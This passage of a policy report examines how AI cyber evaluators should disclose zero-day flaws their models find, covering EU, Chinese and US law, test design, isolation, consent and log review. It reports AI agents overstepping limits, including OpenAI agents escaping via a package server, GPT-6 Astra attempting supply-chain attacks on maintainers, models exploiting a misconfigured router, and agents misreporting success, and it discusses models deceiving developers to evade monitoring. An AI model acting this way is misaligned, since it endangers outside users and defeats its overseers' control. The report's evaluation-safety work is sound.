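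Under the other definition, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if reliable evidence shows that a "malicious actor" has used it against a system whose owner had not agreed to this. A zero-day that a model finds in a sealed test environment doesn't meet this condition. According to the Act's preamble, flaws found without malicious intent, in good-faith testing, "should not be subject to mandatory notification." So a vendor that receives an evaluator's report doesn't have to tell the authorities about the flaw unless it has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it.

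If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the evaluator's message may start the 24 hours the manufacturer has to report it under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, including what it learns from outside sources such as customer complaints or press reports. An evaluator that notices signs of a real attack while checking a finding should therefore make them prominent in its report.

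The escape through Artifactory in July 2026 would have been a harder case if the duty had already applied, because OpenAI's own agents exploited the flaw without the company's permission. The Act does not define "malicious actor", and nobody at OpenAI meant any harm, so on a literal reading the flaw was probably not actively exploited. But the authorities want these warnings to learn which flaws are being used against real systems. This one had been, so a vendor in that position would be wise to report it.

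#### Flaws in components

Article 13(6) of the EU Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a duty to report a flaw in somebody else's software. A manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its own product, including an open-source one, must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, even if no attack has taken place. The manufacturer must also deal with the flaw in its own product and, if it writes a fix for the component, share it with the maintainer.

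Suppose an AI laboratory sells a coding tool that runs on customers' computers and contains QuickJS, the JavaScript engine in which Irregular's system found a flaw. If one of the laboratory's evaluations reveals another flaw in QuickJS, the laboratory will have to tell the maintainers. The text makes no exception for flaws that an evaluation team finds. If none of the laboratory's products contains QuickJS, this duty does not apply, although the flaw is just as dangerous to everyone else.

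This duty does not take effect until December 2027, under the timetable in the Act's final article (European Union, 2024). A chatbot that people reach only through a website would probably fall outside the Act, which covers remote services mainly when a product needs them to work. A university group or government institute that markets no software has no such duty.

### Voluntary reporting in Europe

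Under Article 15 of the Act, any other person or organisation "may notify any vulnerability" to a CSIRT or to ENISA, but doesn't have to. If an outsider reports a flaw that attackers are already using, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. The Act contains no similar requirement for other flaws, and CSIRTs may deal with mandatory reports first. An evaluator who finds a zero-day that attackers aren't yet using therefore shouldn't assume that a report to the authorities will reach the people who can fix it.

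An older European Union directive, NIS2 (2022), provides a better route. Article 12 requires each member state to appoint a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) as a trusted intermediary between finders and vendors. The team identifies and contacts the organisations concerned, helps the finder, and negotiates when the details will become public. It must also accept anonymous reports and follow them up diligently. These duties all fall on governments, and the directive's preamble describes disclosure as a "voluntary framework", so an evaluator need not use the team. It is most useful when a flaw affects many products or a vendor doesn't answer.

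### China's rules of 2021

China's rules on flaws in network products, which took effect in September 2021, require product providers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days and to warn upstream suppliers whose components are affected. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists no general duty to report for people who find flaws in other companies' products. The rules only encourage these people to notify the provider and the state's databases. HackerOne's translated extract from the rules, *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, also uses the word "encourages" for such reports.

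In a footnote to *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) read the rules more broadly, suggesting that researchers who discover flaws in other companies' code must report them to the ministry too. As evidence, they cite Chinese regulators' decision to suspend a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, an open-source component it did not own. The suspension shows what the authorities expect of a large cloud company, but losing a partnership is different from being penalized for breaking the rules. Alibaba Cloud might also have had duties as a provider or an operator.

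Chinese law defines "network operator" broadly enough to include most companies that run a network. Duan and Xie say that operators must verify and repair flaws in their own systems. A recent guide for lawyers, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), adds that operators must report these flaws to the ministry within two days. If that is right, a Chinese evaluator that finds a zero-day in software it runs itself may have to report it. The legal text only encourages reporting when the evaluator downloaded the program just to test it, but an evaluator in China would be rash to rely on that after what happened to Alibaba Cloud.

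The restrictions on disclosure are clearer. Finders may not publish a flaw before the provider has repaired it, unless they first assess the matter with the provider and go through the authorities. They also may not publish tools made specifically for attacks, or give undisclosed details of a flaw to anyone overseas except the product's provider. If a Chinese evaluator testing an American model found a flaw in a foreign vendor's program, it could therefore tell the vendor, but not the model's developer unless the two were the same company. An organisation that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan and may have to suspend business if it refuses to correct the breach or causes serious consequences.

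The rules also affect evaluators outside China. Cary and Del Rosso write that companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products, including ones that outsiders report to them. The ministry shares these reports with a national response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. A private report to one of these companies may therefore reach an intelligence service before a patch exists. This risk is a reason to ask the company how quickly it can repair the flaw, but seldom a good reason to withhold the report, since the company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about.

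### Laws on AI incidents

Newer laws require AI developers to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A European code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
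|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", for example "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a state office | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours |
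| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it, to the EU's AI Office | A "serious incident", one that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm such as death or serious damage to property | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A zero-day vulnerability in an evaluator's log file does not fit any of these definitions, because it has not yet hurt anyone. California's law treats harm from a catastrophic risk as a critical safety incident, but a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury.

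The last kind of critical safety incident in SB 53 requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. If a model used deception to escape a cybersecurity test, the exclusion might not apply, because the test was designed to measure something else. The incident would then be reportable because the model deceived its developer, regardless of any flaw it used.

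The break-in at Hugging Face fits the European code better. The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including cyberattacks, among the incidents to be reported within five days. But a report under any of these laws goes to a government office, and none of them requires the developer to tell the maintainer of a flawed program. They also place no reporting duty on outside evaluators, so a university group that found the same flaw with the same model would not have to report it under these laws.

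### The legal risk of finding a flaw

Computer misuse laws can make it risky to find a flaw and admit finding it. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act created a similar offence in 1990, with no defence for good-faith research. A later amendment makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for computer crime. Sending an exploit privately to a maintainer should be safe under that amendment, but posting one online is less clearly safe.

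Most evaluations fall outside these laws because they take place on the evaluator's own machines. Zhang and colleagues hosted their own copy of Home Assistant, so they needed nobody's permission to break into it, although software licences and copyright law can still restrict how people take programs apart. Testing an exploit on a company's live server is legally riskier. If an agent attacks an outside company and the evaluator neither planned nor foresaw it, prosecutors would have difficulty applying the main offences in both countries, which require intention or knowledge. The victim could still sue the evaluator for negligence.

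The US Justice Department announced in May 2022 that federal prosecutors should decline to charge people for good-faith security research. Its policy defines this as accessing a computer "solely for purposes of good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" of a flaw. The research must be designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the results primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer.

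This definition fits AI evaluation imperfectly, because an evaluator tests a program to learn about the model, and it is debatable whether that counts as acting "solely" to test or correct a flaw. Prosecutors would probably overlook this if the evaluator had reported the flaw. An evaluator that had kept the flaw secret to test future models would find it harder to argue that it had used the discovery primarily to protect users. The policy thus gives evaluators a practical reason to report flaws, even though no statute requires them to. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, and the company that owns the computer can still sue.

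Legal protection for researchers in Europe varies by country. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act acknowledge that researchers may face criminal or civil liability in some member states, and they encourage governments to adopt guidelines against prosecution and an exemption from civil liability. An ENISA infographic describes national disclosure policies as a requirement meant to protect ethical hackers who follow good practice, but NIS2 itself only encourages these protections, so an evaluator must still check national law.

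Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase anyone's liability. This protects the act of reporting, but it doesn't excuse an unlawful break-in that produced the finding. An evaluator that broke the law may therefore be legally safer keeping quiet, even though users need it to report the hazard. Anonymous reporting through a CSIRT reduces this problem, although a vendor may guess who sent a report if few groups could have produced it.

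### Liability for keeping quiet

Even if no statute requires a report, a user whose data is stolen might still sue an evaluator that knew about the flaw and said nothing. Medical researchers have worried about similar lawsuits for years. *Finding Fault?* (2014), a study of American law on genetic research by Pike, Rothenberg and Berkman, found no statute or court decision that directly addressed whether researchers are liable for failing to tell participants about an incidental finding, but concluded that there was a small possibility of liability.

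A participant would have to show that the researcher owed her a duty and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. A software user would find almost every step harder. American courts do not generally require people to rescue strangers. *Tarasoff* is an exception based on a special relationship, and a court might not see one between an evaluator and a model. The user would also have to show that a report would have led to a repair before the attack, and that she would have installed it. Most of the flaws that Wang and colleagues reported still had no patch when they last updated their paper, so a timely repair is far from certain. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages for carelessness if the only loss is money.

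Pike and colleagues expected the risk to grow, because courts partly judge carelessness by what others in a profession normally do. As more researchers agree that they ought to return findings, and more of them do so, it becomes easier to argue that a researcher who stays silent was careless. The same could happen to AI evaluators. Irregular, Wang and colleagues, and several other groups already report the flaws they find, and if every serious evaluator does so, a court may come to treat reporting as the standard and silence as careless. A user would still have to establish that the evaluator owed her a duty.

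To make the law more predictable, Pike and colleagues proposed that researchers state in the consent form how they will handle incidental findings. They considered three approaches: returning no findings, returning all the genetic data without interpretation, and returning findings on an agreed list. Participants would then know what to expect, and courts could hold researchers to their promises.

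This solution transfers only partly to software. When a vendor lends an evaluator private code, their contract can specify which flaws the evaluator will report and how soon. Users of the program sign nothing, so a contract cannot take away whatever claims they have. A published disclosure policy is the nearest substitute. Maintainers can learn from it what to expect, and a court might hold the evaluator to it, but it cannot waive the rights of people who have never read it. Evaluators may also promise very little to avoid being sued. The consent-form proposal has the same weakness, since a form can be perfectly clear while promising to report no findings.

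### Government evaluators

A state that discovers a flaw may want to keep it for spying. The United States decides such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several departments weigh the benefits of disclosure against the flaw's value for intelligence or military use. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the process as generally favouring disclosure. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, runs a similar procedure that also starts from a presumption of disclosure.

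It is unclear whether these procedures cover the two countries' AI testing institutes. The public versions date from 2017 and 2018, before either institute existed, so they mention neither. The American charter applies when the US government learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which participates in the process, so its discoveries plausibly fall within it. Britain's institute, AISI, is part of the science and technology department, so it is harder to tell whether GCHQ's procedure covers what it finds. However, if AISI asked the National Cyber Security Centre for help contacting vendors, it would be passing the flaw to a part of GCHQ.

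The uncertainty matters to the developers whose models these institutes test. A laboratory that gives an institute early access to a model, or a maintainer who gives it private code, may be helping a government collect flaws. Both would be sensible to ask beforehand whether the institute can report a flaw on its own authority or must first let other agencies decide, and how long that decision may take. The answer also affects users, who have no say in the decision and will not hear about the flaw if the state keeps it secret.

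## Planning the test: targets, consent and isolation

The law leaves most evaluators free to decide what to do about a flaw, so a lot depends on what they decide before the test begins. The plan also determines much of what the test can find, because the software, the task and the marking scheme all affect whether a model comes across a real hazard and whether anyone notices. Irregular found its zero-days after making its tests more realistic, and the table shows the same pattern across four kinds of target.

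| Target | What it adds in realism | Chance of a real finding |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws planted in a real program | Real code, though somebody designed the flaws for a test | Low |
| Old flaws that have since been repaired | Mistakes that programmers really made, though the model may remember them | Moderate |
| Current releases | The task a real attacker faces, with no known answer | High for a strong model |
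| Live networks | Real users, weak passwords and neglected machines | Close to certain on a large network |

### Planted flaws and old flaws

In *HonestCyberEval*, Ristea and Mavroudis tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on Nginx, a widely used web server. The organisers of AIxCC, a US government competition for automated security tools, had planted 14 flaws in a copy of Nginx. For each task, the model received the code that contained one of the flaws and the type of error it had to cause. Ristea and Mavroudis repaired the other 13 flaws beforehand so that they would not interfere. An attempt succeeded if the expected error message appeared, and a model had up to 15 attempts. The best performer, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, triggered 13 of the 14 flaws.

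The model is unlikely to find a zero-day in such a test, because it sees only a small part of the program and is asked to cause one specific error. But the code around the planted flaw is ordinary Nginx code, which may have flaws of its own. If the model triggered one of those, the marking scheme would usually record a failure and prompt the model to try again. If that flaw happened to cause the expected type of error, the scheme would record a success, and nobody would know the model had found something new. Rerunning every crash on the current, unmodified version of Nginx, as in CyberGym, would catch both cases.

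Tests on old flaws are a step closer to real attacks. In ExploitBench, an agent has to run code of its choice in real copies of Google's Chrome browser, using 20 serious flaws from past releases. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to the security company MindFort. On a version that used flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory probably explains part of the gap, since a flaw that has been public for years is likely to be in a model's training data. The newer flaws may also be harder.

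Recent flaws therefore make a better test, but they make the results more dangerous. Many people take weeks or months to install an update, so a working exploit for a flaw that Google fixed in October could still harm them in December. Google doesn't need a report about that flaw, but the evaluator has to guard the exploit almost as carefully as one for a zero-day. Old code can also contain flaws that nobody has reported, as CyberGym found.

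### Current releases and CatastropheBench

An AI search at Microsoft suggests how many unknown flaws current software releases still contain. Cen Zhang's *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2026) describes the results: 59 bug reports on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with 33 CVE numbers and 38 accepted repairs. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. They were looking for flaws rather than measuring a model, but the same flaws would have been in the kernel during a test.

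Lunetta, Karger and Valentine (2026) describe a test in which an AI agent attacks current software releases. Their company, ZeroPath, published the test, *CatastropheBench*, in July 2026. The targets include the Firefox browser, the PostgreSQL database and OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. The agent receives the target's exact version number and full source code but no hint of a flaw, and has to make the target run code of the agent's choosing. Agent and target run in separate containers, sealed-off compartments on a computer, and the agent can reach the target only over an internal network. The agent has no direct route to the internet, and its calls to the AI provider go through a proxy that allows only a short list of addresses.

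To score, the agent must return output that matches a record made inside the target's container, which makes success hard to fake. The same exploit must also work on at least one variant of the target, such as a build for another version of Linux. A score of zero might mean only that the test is broken, so the designers included programs from 2010 and 2015 with well-known flaws. They also added a release of WordPress, the website software, with a serious flaw too recent for any model to have learned about in training.

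Lunetta and colleagues expect a score of zero on the current releases. They treat any success as an incident to "be audited under restricted handling", not as a leaderboard result. This rule is sensible because staff know in advance that a success is dangerous and that few people should see it. Secrecy keeps the exploit away from attackers, but people who run the software remain at risk until somebody repairs it, and Lunetta and colleagues don't describe a way to notify the software's makers. An evaluator who adopts the test should add one before the first run.

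The strict marking can also hide hazards. If an agent breaks into the standard build of PostgreSQL but its exploit fails on the variant, the official score is zero, yet everyone who runs the standard build is exposed. The same is true of an attack that crashes a server without taking control of it. Somebody therefore has to read the failed attempts as well as the score.

The expectation of zero was already doubtful by September 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, reported that Astra had reached the top level of OpenAI's scale for cyber risk. One way a model can reach this level, as OpenAI defines it, is by finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. MindFort writes that Astra found two zero-days before its release and combined them in one attack, and that OpenAI disclosed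 both to the maintainers. An evaluator who runs CatastropheBench on a model this strong should prepare for it to succeed.

A score of zero would also be less reassuring than it sounds, because a model could fail to break into OpenSSH and still break into software that fewer people have checked. Lunetta and colleagues argue that a test like theirs would have given warning before OpenAI's agents escaped in July. That is uncertain, because the agents escaped through a package server, whereas the targets in CatastropheBench are some of the most closely examined programs in the world.

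### Zero Energy

AISI used to include a weak route in its simulated networks for models to find. Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has no such route. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. The agents started without any login details and had to obtain the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research part of the network.

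GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

The two successful models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research" (quoted in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built tools or repaired existing ones. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the work drew on cryptography, operating system internals and communication protocols. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

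A model doing original research may exploit a mistake in how the evaluator set up the network, or a known flaw that the evaluator hasn't patched, rather than a zero-day. Both were possible in Zero Energy. AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services directly. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly on simulated machines. But the network also used real Microsoft software, which could contain flaws that Microsoft doesn't know about.

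The risk to third parties depends on which kind of weakness a model used. A misconfigured router in a simulated company endangers nobody else, whereas an unknown flaw in Windows would affect a huge number of people. An evaluator can tell which kind it was by correcting the configuration, turning the missing protections back on, installing every patch and repeating the attack. If the attack still works, it probably relies on something the vendor needs to hear about. This check takes skilled work after the score is known, so the evaluator should include it in the plan.

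The router mistake is also a warning about isolation, because it got through even though experts had reviewed the network's design. It did no damage outside because it was internal and AISI kept internet access off throughout. A similar mistake at the outer boundary could have let an agent without safeguards reach real companies. Before a test begins, people who did not build the environment should try to break out of it.

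### ARTEMIS and live networks

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents attack a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The network was in use, and its owner had given permission. The professionals found 49 different flaws, and each found at least one that gave control of a system. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, and 9 of its 11 findings were valid. Many of the weaknesses were problems the university could fix on its own, such as default passwords and outdated software.

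Since the researchers couldn't isolate the agents from real users, they relied on rules and supervision. The university's disclosure policy gave testers legal protection and prohibited seriously disruptive acts. The researchers listed the parts of the network that an agent could attack and put everything else out of bounds, including outside vendors and cloud providers. They also banned phishing and anything likely to lock accounts, destroy data or cause an outage. A researcher watched each agent throughout its run, and the university's IT staff watched the network. The team could stop an agent by killing its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. No agent went out of bounds, and the university repaired all the flaws before the researchers published.

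These precautions made the test less realistic. The IT staff knew about it and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, so the results are weak evidence about whether an agent could get past an alert defender. The trade-off was reasonable because the precautions protected the people who depended on the network.

Human supervision may work less well with newer models. ARTEMIS already ran up to eight subordinate agents at once, and someone watching a faster and more capable system may not understand what it has done until after it has caused damage. A technical limit on which network addresses the agent can reach is a better first defence, with a human observer as the second.

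### Agreeing beforehand what to return

In *Handling incidental findings in genomic research*, the bioethicist Jeffrey Kahn cites reports of incidental findings in 13 to 40% of people who have research MRI scans. Kahn advises researchers to decide in advance how they will handle such findings and to write the plan into both the study protocol and the consent form. The ethics board can then object before anyone is at risk.

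A decision made in advance is also harder for evaluators to change in their own favor. Once they have a zero-day, they may find reasons to keep it for a while, because it can earn them a bounty or publicity, or become a valuable secret question for testing future models. A rule they write before the test, when they don't know what they will find or whom it will embarrass, is more likely to be fair to users.

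Participants in medical research can often choose not to hear about findings. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine protects a person's wish not to know about her own health as well as her right to know. For example, many people whose parent had Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder with no cure, decide not to be tested because a positive result would worry them for the rest of their lives and they could do nothing about it.

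The right not to know is harder to defend when treatment exists. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genes also check for certain dangerous variants, mostly ones doctors could act on, and report any they found, whatever the patient preferred. Many ethicists and doctors objected, and a year later the College changed its advice so that patients could decline. The change shows how much weight a patient's choice carries in medicine, even when the information could save her life.

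### Whose consent a test needs

The owner of a live system has to agree before anyone attacks it, but the owner's permission has limits. A university can allow an attack on its own servers but not on those of a cloud company that stores its files, which is why Lin and colleagues put outside providers out of bounds. The university also couldn't realistically ask every student and member of staff whose data was on the network, so the rules of the test had to protect them.

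An evaluator who tests its own copy of an open-source program normally needs nobody's permission, but the test may still send the maintainers many reports at once. If that is likely, the evaluator should contact the maintainers beforehand and ask how they want to receive the reports. The evaluator can't realistically ask the program's users for consent, which is a reason to isolate the test more strictly and handle exploits carefully.

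The company that supplies the model has to agree as well, particularly if the evaluator wants it without its usual safeguards. While negotiating this, the evaluator should get written permission to report flaws in other people's software without asking the company each time. Permission will be much harder to get after a test has produced an embarrassing result.

A maintainer who declines to hear about a flaw leaves thousands of users exposed, and those users did not make that choice and probably don't know about it. The medical model, on which the evaluator might respect the maintainer's wish and say nothing, fits this case less well because a patient who declines to know about an aneurysm mainly risks her own health.

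Medicine has cases like this too, because relatives can share a genetic risk. A man with Huntington's disease refused to let his doctors tell his pregnant daughter about the diagnosis. In 2020 the High Court in England held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his confidentiality, but that they had not breached that duty. So even in medicine, a patient's choice counts for less when the information matters to someone else's health.

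A volunteer maintainer can still reasonably refuse to fix a flaw, but she has a weaker claim not to be told about it. She gave her code away and never promised to read reports from strangers, so an evaluator shouldn't bombard her with messages or demand a repair within days. The evaluator may need to look for someone else who can help, such as another developer on the project or a company that distributes the program. A vendor that sells the software has much less reason to refuse, because its customers are paying for it and expect it to be safe.

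If a project accepts no reports and nobody else can repair it, a test may create an exploit without giving anyone a way to fix the flaw. An evaluator who is still planning can usually avoid this most easily by picking another target, since a model can normally be measured on other programs. The case for avoiding a neglected program is weaker if it runs something important, such as a hospital's equipment, because its neglect won't deter attackers. The evaluator should then arrange help from a national response team before starting.

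### The Linux patch experiment

In 2020 two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether someone could sneak flaws into Linux by disguising them as small repairs. They emailed a handful of patches to the kernel's maintainers under false names. They planned to reveal the deception as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, before the harmful code could enter Linux. They did not ask the maintainers for consent, and consulted the university's ethics board only afterwards. The board decided that this was not research on human subjects.

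The dispute escalated in April 2021, when a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, suspected that new patches from the same research group were another experiment and stopped accepting contributions from the university. Kernel developers then re-examined more than 400 of its past contributions and found most were sound. None of the harmful patches from the experiment had entered the kernel. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper.

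The threat they studied was real. An attacker exposed in 2024 had spent about two years gaining the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression program used on many Linux systems, and had then inserted a hidden way into those systems. But the importance of the question didn't entitle Wu and Lu to experiment on people without asking them. Maintainers had to judge whether to accept each patch, so they were subjects of the experiment in any ordinary sense, whatever the ethics board concluded. They lost time to it and then had to wonder which other contributions were fake.

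Asking for consent would have made the study harder, because reviewers who expect a test look more carefully, but it was still possible. The researchers could have asked the project's leaders for permission and told volunteers that a test might come in the next six months. They could also have paid reviewers to examine patches to a private copy of the kernel. Lin and colleagues obtained informed consent from their ten professionals and paid each $2,000.

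AI evaluators could easily repeat the mistake. A team that sends a model's patches to real projects to see how many they accept is experimenting on the maintainers, even if it thinks it is only measuring the model. An agent may also target people without being told to. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding reports attempts to attack software through the people who maintain it. A plan should therefore prohibit contact with anyone outside the test, and the isolation should make it impossible.

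### A written plan

The details depend on the target, but a plan for testing a strong model on the current releases of six open-source servers could read as follows. The numbers are only examples.

1. The agent will attack the six named programs and nothing else. Before the first run, the team will check that each project accepts private reports and replace any that doesn't. The team will keep every crash, including those that earn no marks, and rerun it on the newest release.
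2. The model's developer will agree in writing that the team may report flaws in third-party software without further approval. If the team later adds a live system, its owner must first sign a list of what the agent may attack. Any experiment that depends on how outsiders respond will need their consent and an ethics review.
3. The agent and its targets will run on a network with no route to the internet, apart from a proxy that reaches only the model provider. The team will install all the software it needs in advance. Somebody who did not build the environment will try to escape from it before the test, and only four named people will be able to read the logs.
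4. Priya Shah will receive every possible finding within one working day, and Tom Reed will replace her when she is away. Either of them can contact a maintainer without asking the client or the managers who want the results.
5. Anyone on the team can stop a run. A run will stop automatically if the agent tries to reach a forbidden address or attacks the test equipment. All runs will stop if an agent gets out, or if more than ten possibly serious findings are waiting for someone to check them.
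6. The team will begin with a small trial and use it to estimate how many findings it will have to check. It will set aside money and staff time for that number before the main test, and will cut the number of runs if it can't afford them.

The limit on unchecked findings matters because running a model is now cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median success on Zero Energy cost $168, which would pay for only a few hours of an expert's time. An evaluator can therefore find far more possible flaws than its staff can examine, and each one might be a danger the evaluator knows about and hasn't dealt with.

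Shah's independence also matters because the people who run a test want to finish it, and their client may not want the delay or publicity that a serious finding brings. Large clinical trials face similar pressure, so many have an independent committee that reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. A small university group can't afford a committee, but it can ask a colleague from another department to take the role.

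Some tests need only part of this. A test on planted flaws in an old copy of Nginx might need a one-page plan, with a sentence on who will look at unexpected crashes. A group that can't pay for the precautions a current release requires can use older targets and accept a less realistic measurement. Either way, someone outside the team should hold a dated copy of the plan so that nobody can quietly change the rules after seeing what the model has found.

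## Checking the results: the duty to look, false alarms and cost

An agent that spends days attacking six servers leaves a long transcript of its commands, the programs' output and its own notes on what to try next. Scoring uses almost none of this, so a flaw that the agent found and then abandoned will go unnoticed unless somebody searches the log. An evaluator that accepts a duty to disclose the flaws it knows about still has to decide whether it must search its logs for others.

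### Is there a duty to look?

Many medical researchers think they have no duty to look for incidental findings. In interviews reported in *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings*, many respondents felt that researchers should concentrate on their research and need not examine scans as a doctor would. A biobank director said of a researcher who overlooks something, "you can't blame him if he's not alert."

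That view assumes that a person looks at each scan and may or may not notice something, but an automated test can run without anyone looking at the results. If evaluators only had to report what they noticed, they could escape the duty by letting software do the scoring and never opening the logs.

The bioethicists Gliwa and Berkman asked whether genetics researchers who must disclose important findings must also search for them. *An obligation to look for incidental findings in genomics research?*, from the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, summarises their three conditions for such a duty, all of which must hold. The information must benefit the participant, the researchers must be in a unique position to find it and pass it on, and the search must not take too much time, effort or money away from the research. Gliwa and Berkman concluded that genetics researchers had no duty to look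 yet. Participants could seldom get the information elsewhere, but it did them little good and was expensive to produce. The duty might arise once the analysis became cheaper and more useful, and end once ordinary clinics offered the same tests.

Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020), in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, reach a similar conclusion from the duty of rescue. If researchers must disclose a certain kind of finding because the benefit is large and the burden is acceptable, they must also hunt for it whenever hunting meets the same two conditions. A burden is acceptable for a research institution if it doesn't seriously endanger the institution's main purpose. They place the duty on institutions because institutions make the rules, so a junior scientist with no budget for extra analysis would do nothing wrong by leaving it out.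 They concede that hunting may still be too burdensome in genetics, but they expect that to change.

Savulescu also co-wrote *A Just Standard* (Graham, Hallowell and Savulescu 2021), which defends a narrower duty. It argues that brain researchers must look for incidental findings only as far as distributive justice requires, and that the basic care a state owes its citizens often doesn't include such a search. It also argues against basing the duty on benefit to participants, partly because nobody can say, for many brain abnormalities, whether the participant would be better off knowing.

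This difficulty is smaller in software, where an evaluator can test a finding on the newest release and maintainers can usually fix the problem. It is therefore easier to judge whether searching test logs would help. For example, a search may well find something useful in logs of attacks on the current release of a popular server, but probably not in logs of attacks on a program from 2010.

The condition about unique access fits software badly. Participants depend less on the researcher if a clinic offers the same genetic test, but a software flaw that other people can find is more urgent to report, because some of them may be attackers. Wider access does make it more likely that somebody has already reported the flaw. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for which the security company AISLE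 had supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. An evaluator can check the project's recent changes before writing a report, but it can't assume that somebody else has already reported the flaw.

### Searching the logs by machine

AI has changed the condition about burden the most. Cyphers, Krishnasamy and Weintraub, in *AI and Incidental Findings*, describe the same change in radiology. A radiologist may recommend another scan for a spot on a patient's lung, and the doctor who ordered the first scan may never act on it. Northwestern University used software to find such recommendations in new reports. It flagged about 5% of imaging studies, or 68 a day. It caught 77% of the recommendations and rarely raised a false alarm.

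Cyphers and colleagues argue that radiologists now have a duty to run this kind of software on past reports as well. Rereading old reports by hand would have taken too much time from current patients, but the software makes checking them an easy rescue. They limit the duty to fairly recent reports and excuse hospitals where the resulting follow-up would overwhelm the staff.

The argument applies well to the first stage of checking a test. A model can read a transcript for much less than the transcript cost to produce, and flag crashes that don't match the intended flaw, notes where the agent remarks on something odd, and connections to machines outside the test. The evaluator can also automatically rerun every crashing input on current software, which is how Wang and colleagues cut 759 crashes to 35 before anyone had to study the causes. If an evaluator can do both for the cost of a few extra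 runs, it has no good excuse for not checking its logs.

Old logs are also more useful than old scans. Cyphers and colleagues worry that a finding from years ago may already have caused harm or proved harmless. But if an input from an old test still breaks the newest release, reporting it is about as useful now as it would have been then.

The later stages are harder to automate. In the hospital, a radiologist had already judged that the spot needed attention, and the software only had to find the sentence. Nobody qualified has judged an agent's notes, and Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes declared success too early or wrongly. Searching transcripts for claims of success will therefore turn up many mistakes. Software can find candidates with little effort, but somebody still has to work out which are real.

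### The UK Biobank scans

UK Biobank, a health study of 500,000 volunteers, has measured what happens when researchers look harder for incidental findings. It is scanning 100,000 of the volunteers, and it compared two ways of handling such findings in the first 1,000. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

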